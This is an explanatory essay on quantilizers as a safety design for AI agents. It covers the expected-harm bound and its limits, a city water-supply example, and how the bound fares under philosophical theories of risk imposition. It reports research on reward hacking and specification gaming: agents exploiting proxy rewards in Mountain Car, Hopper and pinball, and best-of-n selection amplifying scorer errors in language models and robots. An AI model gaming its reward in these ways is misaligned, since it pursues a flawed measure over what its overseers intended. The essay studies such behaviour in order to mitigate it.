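# Is a quantilizer's limit on expected cost ethically adequate?

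## What does a quantilizer guarantee about harm?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that pursues a goal, but not as hard as it can. A conventional optimizer looks for the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that its designers have some reason to trust, keeps the best-scoring fraction, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety theory, set out the idea in 2015 and presented it at a workshop of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2016. The reference entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum where Taylor and others discussed the idea, describes it as more a theoretical tool than something engineers could readily build.

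Interest in quantilizers rests on a theorem that the expected harm from a quantilizer's choice is at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from the trusted actions. This holds even if the designers cannot describe the harm they are worried about. Because expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, a quantilizer can still, on rare occasions, pick an action that kills thousands of people. Whoever deployed the system would have exposed those people to that risk. Philosophers have long argued about when it is permissible to expose others to a risk of harm, and their arguments bear on whether this limit is good enough. Applying them requires knowing exactly what the theorem covers.

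### Why maximizing goes wrong

A designer gives an AI system its goal either by writing down a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) or by having the system learn one from examples. Either way, the function omits something. In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, Taylor gives the example of a system that is meant to win money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores market crashes. The omission hardly matters if the system is a weak trader, but a strong trader can find strategies that crash the market, and if one of those earns the most, a maximizer will choose it.

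*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, places such failures under Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once they optimize for the measure. The mildest form, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. A coach who drafts basketball players by height will get good players on average, though not as good as their heights suggest. Quantilizers are a response to extremal Goodhart, in which the measure and the goal agree well in ordinary cases, but strong optimization leads to unusual cases where they no longer do. Testing with a weak optimizer may not reveal the problem, because a weak optimizer never reaches those cases.

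A small error in an agent's values can lead to catastrophe if the agent maximizes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who can check how often an agent's values disagree with human values and deploy it only if disagreement is rare. Their smallest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one in which the trains collide, 0. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the collision at 1 is right about three-quarters of the settings, but if it maximizes, it will make the trains collide. For a world with a continuum of states, Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic value function will pass the test however strict the researchers make it, as long as they tolerate any disagreement. They add that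 they have proved only that such functions exist, and training may be unlikely to produce one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that reward only outcomes. It gives conditions under which virtually any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe once the agent is competent enough. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Bringing down the grid takes skill, and an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it could do little damage. The paper also proves that limiting capability by the right amount gives outcomes that are valuable as well as safe. A quantilizer addresses the same problem differently, by limiting the agent's search without reducing its knowledge. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers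 as one possible way forward.

### How the choice works

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a utility function and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution, written γ, assigns a probability to each available action. It might, for instance, reflect how likely a human in the same position would be to take that action. The choice then runs as follows:

1. Rank all the actions by expected utility.
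2. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up the base probabilities, and stop when the total reaches q.
3. Draw one of the actions passed on the way down, at random and in proportion to their base probabilities.

"The top 1%" therefore means 1% of the base distribution's probability, which may cover many actions or only a few. Suppose an agent has four actions with base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, in rising order of utility. With q = 0.2, it keeps the last two, whose base probabilities add up to 0.2. Dividing each by 0.2 gives chances of 0.75 and 0.25. With q = 0.1, it keeps all of the best action's 0.05 but only 0.05 of the next action's 0.15. Dividing by 0.1 gives each a chance of 0.5.

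The quantilizer takes an action a with probability Q(a), which equals γ(a)/q above the cut and 0 below it. The action at the cut receives the remaining probability. If several actions tie at the cut, the guarantee is the same whether they are put in any order, as Taylor allows, or split the remainder in proportion to their base probabilities, as in the version that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives.

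At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer that chooses only among actions to which the base distribution gives some probability.

### The bound

Dividing by q is the most that the procedure ever does to an action's probability. Now let c be any cost function, meaning any rule that assigns each action an amount of harm, zero or more. Then:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a,

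and so, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution, which completes the proof. We call 1/q the amplification factor. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

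Because the guarantee holds for any cost function c, the designers do not have to know what c is or be able to recognise a harmful action. They need only believe that the base distribution does little harm on average. *Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody inspects the apples. A maximizer whose score happened to favour rot would pick the rotten one.

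The guarantee assumes that an action does the same harm whether the base distribution or the quantilizer selects it, and that the base distribution is as safe as the designers believe. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. The proof also depends on the important assumption that c(a) is never negative, which allows an inequality to be multiplied by c(a) without reversing it.

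### A city's water supply

Suppose an AI system runs the water supply of a city of one million people. Each decision sets the sources, treatment doses and pressures for the coming period. The system's utility function rewards steady pressure and low running costs. The base distribution describes what the city's human operators would do. In that distribution, actions that contaminate the supply and kill 10,000 people have a combined probability of one in a million. The designers choose q = 0.01.

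Drawing from the base distribution gives 0.01 expected deaths from contamination per decision (10,000 deaths times one in a million). The quantilizer can raise the chance of contamination at most a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, which makes one expected death per decision. Other values of q move the ceiling in proportion:

| Rule | Highest chance of contamination in one decision | Expected deaths at that chance | Chance of death for each resident |
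|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Maximizer | certain, if a contaminating action scores highest | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The last column assumes that every resident is equally likely to be among the victims.

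These figures are upper limits, and the 0.01-quantilizer reaches 1 in 10,000 only if every catastrophic action lies in the top 1% of the ranking. If such actions were spread evenly through the ranking, their chance would stay at one in a million, and if they all ranked below the top 1%, it would be zero. The bad case is plausible, though. A utility function that includes the price of disinfectant but not the illness it prevents will rank some kinds of under-treatment highly, so the dangerous actions will be concentrated near the top.

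Designers can also choose an acceptable level of expected error first and then set the fraction q to match, which is how *Embedded Agency* presents the idea. If the city would accept 0.1 expected deaths per decision, q has to be 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. The survey cautions that, under this procedure, lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning. All of these figures are also for a single decision, and a water system makes a great many.

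### Why no other rule does better

A hundredfold increase in expected deaths is not obviously worth the gain in performance. Taylor's second main result shows that, given what the designers know, no other rule can achieve the same performance with a lower guaranteed limit on expected harm. Among all rules whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every non-negative cost function, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

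Suppose some rule R satisfies the cost limit for every cost function. For any action a*, one such function equals 1/γ(a*) at a* and zero everywhere else. The expected cost is then exactly 1 under the base distribution γ and R(a*)/γ(a*) under R. By assumption, R's expected cost is at most 1/q, so R can give a* a probability of at most γ(a*)/q. The rule that gets the most utility under these caps gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

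If a rule puts more weight on some action than a quantilizer would allow, all the harm might come from that action. But this argument for the quantilizer depends on not knowing which actions are dangerous. If the water company's engineers know that the dangerous actions all involve cutting the disinfectant dose, they can forbid such cuts and easily beat the quantilizer. Taylor's theorem identifies the best rule for someone who knows only that the base distribution does little harm on average, so how reassuring it is depends on how often designers know so little. They know a good deal more about a familiar machine like a water plant, so the design makes most sense for harms nobody has thought of.

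### When harms come mixed with benefits

The bound requires that costs are never negative, but actions also have good effects that a utility function leaves out. To analyze this case, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward U, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which they did not. Carey takes human demonstrations as the base distribution and assumes that they lose at most k in implicit reward on average.

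Taylor's original setting is the one where I is never positive. A quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. If I can be positive but never exceeds some limit c, a weaker guarantee survives:

expected true value ≥ expected explicit reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term can be large. In the water supply example, the operators' routine decisions might also save lives in ways the utility function ignores, up to one life per decision, while the designers know only the net effect, an average loss of 0.01 lives per decision. With q = 0.01, the first penalty is one life, as before, and the second is 99 lives, so the floor drops from an expected loss of 1 life to an expected loss of 100. In the worst case, 99% of the operators' choices save one life each and the top-scoring 1% lose 100 lives each. The average is still a loss of 0.01 lives, but the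 quantilizer draws only from that 1%.

So the expected harm in the base distribution has to be small even before any benefits are subtracted. The running example meets this condition by stipulation, since the one-in-a-million figure is the chance of contamination itself. The condition may be harder to establish in practice. MIRI concedes in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in this same situation, where the usual actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

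Carey also describes two cases in which quantilizers lose their advantage. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either the maximizer or plain imitation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, and a quantilizer in between never does. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Against any other rule, an adversary can assign an enormous harm to an action the rule takes more often than the demonstrators did, and offset it in the demonstrators' average with an enormous benefit on an action the rule takes less often than they did.

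Whether anyone can rely on the bound depends mainly on which of these cases describes the real world. The last one looks most realistic for an agent with wide freedom of action, because its choices could have very large unforeseen consequences, both good and bad. A narrow task, where the worst omissions are harms and routine work does no hidden good on a comparable scale, is closer to what Taylor assumed.

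Carey also compared quantilizers with methods that add an imitation term to the objective and then maximize the sum. These methods tend to settle on a single action. When there are so many actions that each has a negligible base probability, settling on one multiplies its probability by an unlimited factor, so no guarantee about harm remains.

### Tests on simple tasks

Carey's paper also reports early experiments on three simulated tasks in which the system received a misleading proxy reward. In a version of Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley, the proxy was how far right the car stood, while true performance was how quickly it finished. Carey recorded 901 demonstrations of this task. In Hopper, which has a one-legged robot, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, while true performance was how long and how far it hopped. This task had 3,835 demonstrations. The third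 task was the Atari game Video Pinball, with 380 demonstrations from an existing dataset. Players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the true score subtracted a penalty for doing this.

Reinforcement learners trained on the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car sat on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Carey built quantilizers by training a network to imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations, and they had higher true performance than the reinforcement learners in every task. Compared with a network that imitated all the demonstrations, however, a quantilizer did clearly better only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

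The results do not match the theory closely. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball had a hidden reward with an upper limit, so the guarantee applied only there, and quantilizers did no better than imitation on it. Carey points to two gaps between theorem and experiment. The system sees a sample of demonstrations, not the distribution behind them, and the trained network only approximates a quantilizer. The first gap can be serious because the samples are small. The top 1% of 380 demonstrations is about four games of pinball, and the top 1% of 3,835 is about 38 episodes of hopping. A disaster that happens once in a million tries would almost certainly be missing from either set. The experiments provide evidence about average performance under a bad reward, but they do not test the bound on rare catastrophes.

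### Best-of-n, a close relative in current use

Developers of language models and robots already use best-of-n sampling, which is close to a quantilizer with q = 1/n. A model produces n candidate outputs, and a scoring system picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n can return an action only if the action appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has an amplification factor of at most 100, the same as a 0.01-quantilizer, and in the water supply example it would have the same ceiling of 1 in 10,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

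That paper also cites a standard result on how far best-of-n can move from the base model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between them. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n = 100. A limit on divergence alone gives much weaker protection than a cap on each action. A rule subject only to the limit of 3.6 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 30%. Best-of-100 cannot do this, because the cap also applies to it.

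In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how true quality changes as n, the number of candidates, grows. They liken the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the prize. With more candidates, the top one is likelier to owe its place to an error in the score. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or has a single turning point. The troublesome case is a rise followed by a fall, because how much selection is worthwhile then depends on where the peak is.

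*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test on simulated robots. At each step, a fixed policy proposed up to 75 candidate movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them for progress and safety. Over all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation only from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, it fell to 4.5%. On some tasks, selection increased violations. In one group, highlighted in the paper because it showed this effect strongly, they rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. Choosing a candidate at random, with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top one helped modestly. With one type of error, it cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%.

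For a fixed set of decisions, Khattar and colleagues discarded every movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then counted how often the best remaining movement was unsafe anyway. This happened in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. Undetected dangers were therefore amplified by a factor of 1.7 in this setting, far less than the 15-fold increase in candidates. This is mildly reassuring about how often a system would come near its ceiling. But violations were common in these tasks even before selection, and the results may not carry over to a disaster that the base policy almost never causes.

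### Imposing a risk

Philosophers say that a person imposes a risk when their conduct exposes someone else to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. In this sense, the city authority that installs the 0.01-quantilizer imposes a risk on residents with every draw, including the draws that leave the water clean. We can judge this risk ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what happens to them afterwards. Ex ante, if the risk is at the quantilizer's ceiling, each resident has the same one-in-a-million chance of dying from the next decision. Ex post, either the contamination does not happen or 10,000 people die, so no possible outcome matches the expected number of deaths, which is one.

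## Is expected cost the right quantity to limit?

In the water supply example, each of the operators' decisions carries 0.01 expected deaths, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that to one. Both figures are averages, and very different risks can have the same average. The table places this example between two others. In the first row, one decision in a hundred kills a single maintenance worker. In the last row, a far more powerful system has a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking an action that kills 10 billion people. That is more people than are alive today, so it represents human extinction.

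| Base chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths, base distribution | Highest chance with q = 0.01 | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | certain | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 10 billion | 0.01 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |

In the first row, the bound allows the quantilizer to kill a worker with every decision. That would happen if the fatal actions made up exactly the top 1% of the ranking, as they might if skipping a safety check saved money. The city would find out quickly and switch the system off. In the last row, the system will almost certainly run for years without hurting anyone, but a failure would leave nobody alive to switch it off.

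Engineers routinely limit averages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the habit of calling the expected number of deaths "the risk" goes back to an influential 1975 study of reactor safety, and some analysts now accept no other meaning. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* objects that a 1 in 1,000 risk of 1,000 deaths is very different from a 1 in 10 risk of 10 deaths, although both equal one expected death. Advocates of precaution, for instance, give priority to preventing the large, improbable accident.

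### Hansson's objection

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that the problem is more basic than the choice of an average. Moral theories are mostly about how to judge acts whose results are settled. Hansson asks what such a theory implies about an act with several possible results, each with some probability. He first called this the causal dilution problem and later the mixture appraisal problem.

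On the conventional view, ethics determines how good or bad each outcome is, and decision theory combines those values with the probabilities to give the value of the gamble. Hansson rejects the assumption that these values and probabilities settle the value of the gamble. Two people could agree about how bad and how likely every outcome is, and still rank the gambles differently without either making a mistake. He also sees no reason to trust judgments about outcomes that are certain more than judgments about uncertain ones, since people often have more experience with uncertain ones.

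Utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce, have two obvious ways to handle gambles, and Hansson finds fault with both. One is to judge the act by what actually happens. Suppose an engineer sends a very heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. On this view she acted rightly, which few people would accept. She also could not have used it beforehand to decide what to do. The other is to judge the act by its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. She could use this beforehand, but it adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. Hansson imagines a polluting factory whose neighbours bear all of the harm to health and get only a small share of the benefits. Expected utility still favours the factory, because its benefits to the whole Swedish population outweigh that harm.

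Hansson holds that a moral assessment of risk must also consider who imposes it, on whom, with what intention and with whose consent. For example, it matters whether people risk their own lives or someone else's to get rich. If he is right, no calculation based only on probabilities and death tolls could show that a quantilizer is acceptable, however low the result.

### One repairman or 10,000 neighbours

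Hansson's main example is a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one person there knows how to repair it. If he goes in, he will finish the repair but then has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to vent the gas, which spares him but gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 chance of dying from the fumes. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths, and venting means 10, so expected value favours sending him in.

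Hansson concedes that sending the man would also be a fairly safe way to keep down the actual number of deaths. If the neighbours' chances are independent of one another, the probability that venting kills nobody is only about 1 in 22,000. He still thinks a rational decision-maker may vent the gas, because sending the man to a likely death would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

Those numbers weaken the example, because venting will probably kill about ten people to spare one, and many readers will think fairness doesn't justify that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a closer case, in which either one person faces a 0.9 chance of death or a hundred people each face a 0.01 chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so maximizing expected value still requires the first option. But spreading the risk adds only a tenth of an expected death, and it is hard to see what would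 be irrational about accepting that.

If a quantilizer's limit is one expected death, that limit does not distinguish between a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of a million residents and the certain death of one worker.

### The case for expected value

People usually defend expected value by arguing that average outcomes approach it in the long run. That argument requires many decisions and no single disaster too large for the others to offset. Another defence works for a single decision and starts from what each person at risk has reason to want.

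Caution about disasters can raise the risk to every person it is meant to protect. The encyclopedia entry illustrates such caution with a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will die. It describes preferring the first option as reasonable, although expected value rules that preference out. If the same fifty people are at risk either way, and each is equally likely to be the single victim, the first option gives each of them a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying and the second a 1 in 100,000 chance. An authority that picks the first option because it dreads disasters therefore doubles each person's risk.

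The economist John Harsanyi generalised this reasoning. He imagined people choosing rules for their society without knowing who in it they will be, each assuming an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that they would choose the rules with the highest expected utility. In the gas leak, someone with an equal chance of being the repairman or any of the neighbours would have about a 9 in 100,000 chance of dying if the repairman goes in, and about a 100 in 100,000 chance if the factory vents the gas. Everybody who cared only about surviving would send him in. Hansson replies that people in such a position need not all use the same rule for choosing under risk, and that if they do, that rule already determines what they choose, so their agreement adds little.

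The argument from individual prospects is strong where survival is all that matters, but it implies indifference between the three base distributions in the three-row table. If everyone in a world of 10 billion people is equally likely to be a victim, any one person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying under each distribution. A defender of expected value can still say that extinction is worse than 10 billion separate deaths, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. The defender would then keep the average but apply it to a different measure of harm. This answers the complaint about large disasters well, but it doesn't address the repairman's case.

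### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Lara Buchak keeps Harsanyi's imaginary choice but changes the rule by which people make it. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) starts with a person deciding whether to leave a dull, stable job worth 4 units of utility for a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the current job's 4, so an expected-utility maximizer would take it.

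The same 4.01 can be calculated in layers. The person is sure of at least 1 unit, has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more after that, and a 1% chance of a final unit. Expected utility multiplies each layer by its probability. Buchak multiplies it by r(p), where r is a risk function that expresses how much the person cares about benefits that arrive only with probability p. The function must have r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as p rises. If r(p) = p², the layers get weights of 1, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, the start-up is worth only 3.1001, and the person should stay put. This function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and Buchak calls people with convex risk functions risk-avoidant. Expected utility is the special case r(p) = p, and she argues that rationality does not require it.

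The rule can be applied to harm by counting each death as a loss of one unit. A chance p of D deaths, with no harm otherwise, then has a risk-weighted cost of D × w(p), where w(p) = 1 − r(1 − p). With r(p) = p², a small chance gets roughly double its usual weight. At the quantilizer's ceiling, the certain death of one worker scores 1, while the contamination and the extinction both score almost exactly 2. A person with this moderately cautious function would prefer the certain death to either gamble but be nearly indifferent between the gambles. A more cautious function, r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), gives w(p) = √p, and the scores become 1, 100 and 100,000. Both functions meet Buchak's conditions, so her theory permits very different verdicts on the same three systems.

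Buchak's theory does not support venting the gas, at least if people behind the veil care only about whether they live or die. However cautious they are, they will prefer a 9 in 100,000 chance of death to a 100 in 100,000 chance. For the same reason, caution about one's own survival does not distinguish between the three risks in the table. A decision-maker who wants to treat extinction as the worst of them has to apply the risk function to the death toll. Even then, Buchak's rule depends only on probabilities, values and an attitude to risk, not on who imposes the risk on whom, so it does not answer that part of Hansson's objection.

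*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the rule so that the worst outcome can receive infinite weight. The extended rule still respects stochastic dominance, the requirement to prefer one option to another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some. People who give the worst outcome infinite weight would reject any system that might cause extinction in favour of one whose worst outcome is milder, whatever the probabilities. No value of q above zero would change their minds, because even q = 1 keeps the base distribution's chance of extinction.

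### Ignoring very small chances

Other philosophers think that expected value gives too much weight to remote disasters. A de minimis risk is one so small that a decision-maker may ignore it. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, considers someone choosing between two shops for the weekly groceries. The route to one of them passes some diplomatic buildings, so there is a very slightly higher chance of colliding with an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and setting off a nuclear war. Because a nuclear war would be so harmful, even this minute chance could outweigh the prices and the length of the drive in an expected-value calculation. Smith thinks that the risk of war should not determine which shop the person chooses.

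The simplest remedy is to ignore every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. The designers would have to apply the threshold after selection, because a chance small enough to ignore in the base distribution may be too large once the quantilizer has multiplied it by a hundred. The remedy also depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. Suppose the one-in-a-million chance of contamination is made up of 100,000 different combinations of valve settings and doses, each with a chance of one in 100 billion. If the designers judged each combination separately, they could dismiss them all as negligible and so ignore the entire risk of contamination.

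Stefánsson and Lundgren, in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), defend giving small chances their full weight. They argue that a theory of how people should decide shouldn't include a threshold below which chances are ignored, because it will either recommend ignoring things nobody should ignore, such as a person's certain death, or be unusable by people with ordinary limits on their time and information. The first problem arises if, for example, each of 100 million people has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. Every individual chance may fall below the threshold, yet about a hundred people will die. Adler reaches a similar view about public policy in *Why De Minimis?* (2007), holding that only policymakers' limited ability to reason could justify a threshold.

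Smith disagrees with both. He believes that ignoring a remote possibility can be rational even when it saves no effort, and he uses abnormality rather than improbability to decide which outcomes may be ignored. An outcome is abnormal if, given the available evidence, it would need some special explanation. A decision-maker may ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes and maximize expected utility over the rest, though Smith also allows people to count every outcome.

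Lundgren and Stefánsson have replied to this version too, with a case in which two options are equally good in every normal state of the world but the second is worse in one abnormal state. Smith's rule, as first stated, permits choosing the second. He answers that ordinary expected utility can break such ties. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson object that risks add up, while abnormality does not seem to. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) argues that reinterpreting the theory can avoid their criticisms to an extent.

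Smith's test is harder for a quantilizer to pass than one might expect. If a human operator poisoned the city's water, there would have to be some explanation, such as a broken gauge or a misread label. A quantilizer draws at random from its top 1%, and if one of the actions there contaminates the supply, drawing it needs no more explanation than drawing any other. Smith's treatment of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, suggests that the presence of such an action in the top 1% would not need special explanation either. If all anyone knows is that building materials release little radon on average, a sample that releases a lot calls for no special explanation, though it would if it had first passed thorough tests. Designers who rely on Taylor's theorem likewise know only that the base distribution does little harm on average, so a harmful action in the top 1% would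 call for no special explanation.

So the two camps probably agree that the city has to count the chance of contamination. They may disagree about whether it also has to count extinction, the last row of the table, especially if nobody can say how the system would cause it. Someone who is permitted to ignore extinction can set its expected cost at zero, with or without the quantilizer. But if it has to be counted, it will outweigh nearly every ordinary benefit of the system once its cost includes the loss of future generations. The quantilizer's bound does not help settle which camp is right.

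### A limit on every cost function at once

The best reply on the quantilizer's behalf is that most of these objections are aimed at limiting expected deaths, and the theorem limits much more than that. Because it holds for every non-negative cost function at once, nobody has to decide which one is morally correct. The running example already yields four such limits:

| What the cost function counts | Expected cost, base distribution | Ceiling with q = 0.01 |
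|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.01 | 1 |
| Whether contamination happens (1 if so, 0 if not) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| The square of the number of deaths | 100 | 10,000 |
| Whether one particular resident dies | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The second row is a limit on the probability of catastrophe. The same reasoning works for any level of severity, so the chances of at least 10 deaths, at least 1,000 and at least a million are each at most 100 times what they are in the base distribution.

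Squaring the number of deaths is one way to treat a disaster as worse than the same number of separate deaths. The three risks, which had the same ceiling on expected deaths, now have different ceilings: 1 for the worker, 10,000 for the contamination and 10 billion for the extinction. A critic who thinks this still understates extinction can cube the deaths or add a cost for the generations that would never exist, without changing the factor of 100.

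The reply also applies to people who reject expected value in favour of Buchak's rule. For a risk-avoidant person, the weight w(p) rises less than proportionately as p grows, so multiplying a probability by 100 multiplies its weight by at most 100. The quantilizer multiplies the chance of reaching each level of harm by at most 1/q, and Buchak's rule adds up the levels, so the quantilizer's risk-weighted cost is also at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every convex risk function. With w(p) = √p, the contamination's score rises only from 10 to 100. The bound can fail for people who are drawn to risk. If r(p) = √p, the score for the worker's death rises from about 0.005 to 1, a factor of 200. Few people would want a city to manage its water supply with that attitude to risk, so this gap seems minor.

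The last row of the table shows a separate limit on each person's chance of death, which partly answers the complaint about the repairman. The quantilizer cannot keep the total low by putting unlimited risk on one person. A worker can face a 0.9 chance of death from a 0.01-quantilizer's decision only if his chance under the human operators was already at least 0.009. If it was one in a million, it can rise to at most 1 in 10,000.

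This breadth is useful because people disagree about what to count as a cost. van de Poel (2025) points out that decisions about risk involve moral uncertainty as well as factual uncertainty, for instance about how to weigh economic effects against health, or individual rights against the greatest good for the greatest number. An authority that minimizes one measure of harm relies on one answer to such questions, while the quantilizer's guarantee covers any answer that can be expressed as a non-negative cost for each action.

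### Where the reply runs out

The theorem limits expected cost to a fixed multiple of its value under imitation, but whether a risk is acceptable also depends on its size. The choice of q can therefore depend heavily on the cost function, even though the multiple is the same for each. Moving from imitation to q = 0.01 adds at most 0.99 to expected deaths, but up to 9,900 to expected squared deaths. Someone who values savings on pumping and disinfectant highly enough might accept the first increase but find the savings far too small to justify the second. *When to use quantilization* argues that plain imitation is the best choice for many utility functions, since a smaller q allows more hidden loss. It says selection is worth the risk only if some fairly common actions do much better than average, and that those actions must be better still when one has to allow for a larger hidden loss.

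A narrower form of Hansson's objection also holds. A cost function gives each action a number that can include broken promises or violated rights as well as deaths, but not moral features that belong to the whole lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that even a very broad description of outcomes leaves out the moral significance of risk-taking itself, which is not a property of any single outcome.

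Fairness between people is one such feature. Suppose the city has 100 districts of 10,000 residents, and for each district, one action would poison everyone in it. Each of these actions has a base probability of 1 in 100 million, so the total is again one in a million. One district has old pipes that are expensive to flush, so under-treating its water ranks in the top 1%, while the other 99 fatal actions rank below the cut. The quantilizer then gives that district's residents a one-in-a-million chance of death and everyone else none. Expected deaths are still 0.01, as they were under the human operators, and every ceiling holds. But 10,000 people now bear all of a risk that the city used to share equally. Costs assigned to each action separately cannot capture this, because each action poisons one district and the unfairness lies in how the probabilities are distributed across the actions.

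No choice of cost function limits how bad a single outcome can be. A ceiling on expected squared deaths only requires worse outcomes to be rarer, and they can still be as bad as the base distribution allows. A quantilizer never takes an action that ranks below its cut, but a catastrophic action may rank above it. Regardless of how the utility function ranks actions, the quantilizer is sure to exclude only those that have zero probability under the base distribution. If human operators might do something that kills everyone once in a trillion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer might do it once in 10 billion.

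## Do people have a right not to be exposed to a small chance of disaster?

A resident of the city could accept all of the designers' figures and still object that nobody was entitled to risk her life. She would be claiming a right, which limits what other people may do to her even when it would do more good overall. Nearly everyone agrees that people have a right not to be killed, but it is much less clear what this right implies about conduct that will probably kill nobody.

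Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state based on individual rights. Some harms violate a person's rights, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick asked how small the chance of such a harm can be and still violate them. In the water supply example, each resident's chance of dying from a decision is one in 100 million under the human operators and at most one in a million under the 0.01-quantilizer.

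### The problem of paralysis

If people have a right not to be killed, perhaps they also have a right not to be exposed to any risk of death, however slight. Hansson replies that a right this strict would make human society impossible. Nobody could drive through a town, since any driver might hit someone, or heat a house with coal, since the smoke slightly raises the neighbours' health risks. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

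In the water supply example, such a right would forbid using either the quantilizer or human operators, because both carry some chance of contamination. It would also forbid closing the waterworks, which would expose people to disease from other sources. A right that rules out all three options doesn't help the city choose between them.

A workable theory of rights would have to permit ordinary risks, such as driving, without letting people impose the harms of their projects on others. If we dropped the right and permitted any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, we would allow driving, but also Hansson's polluting factory, which harms its neighbours mostly for other people's benefit.

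### A threshold for the right

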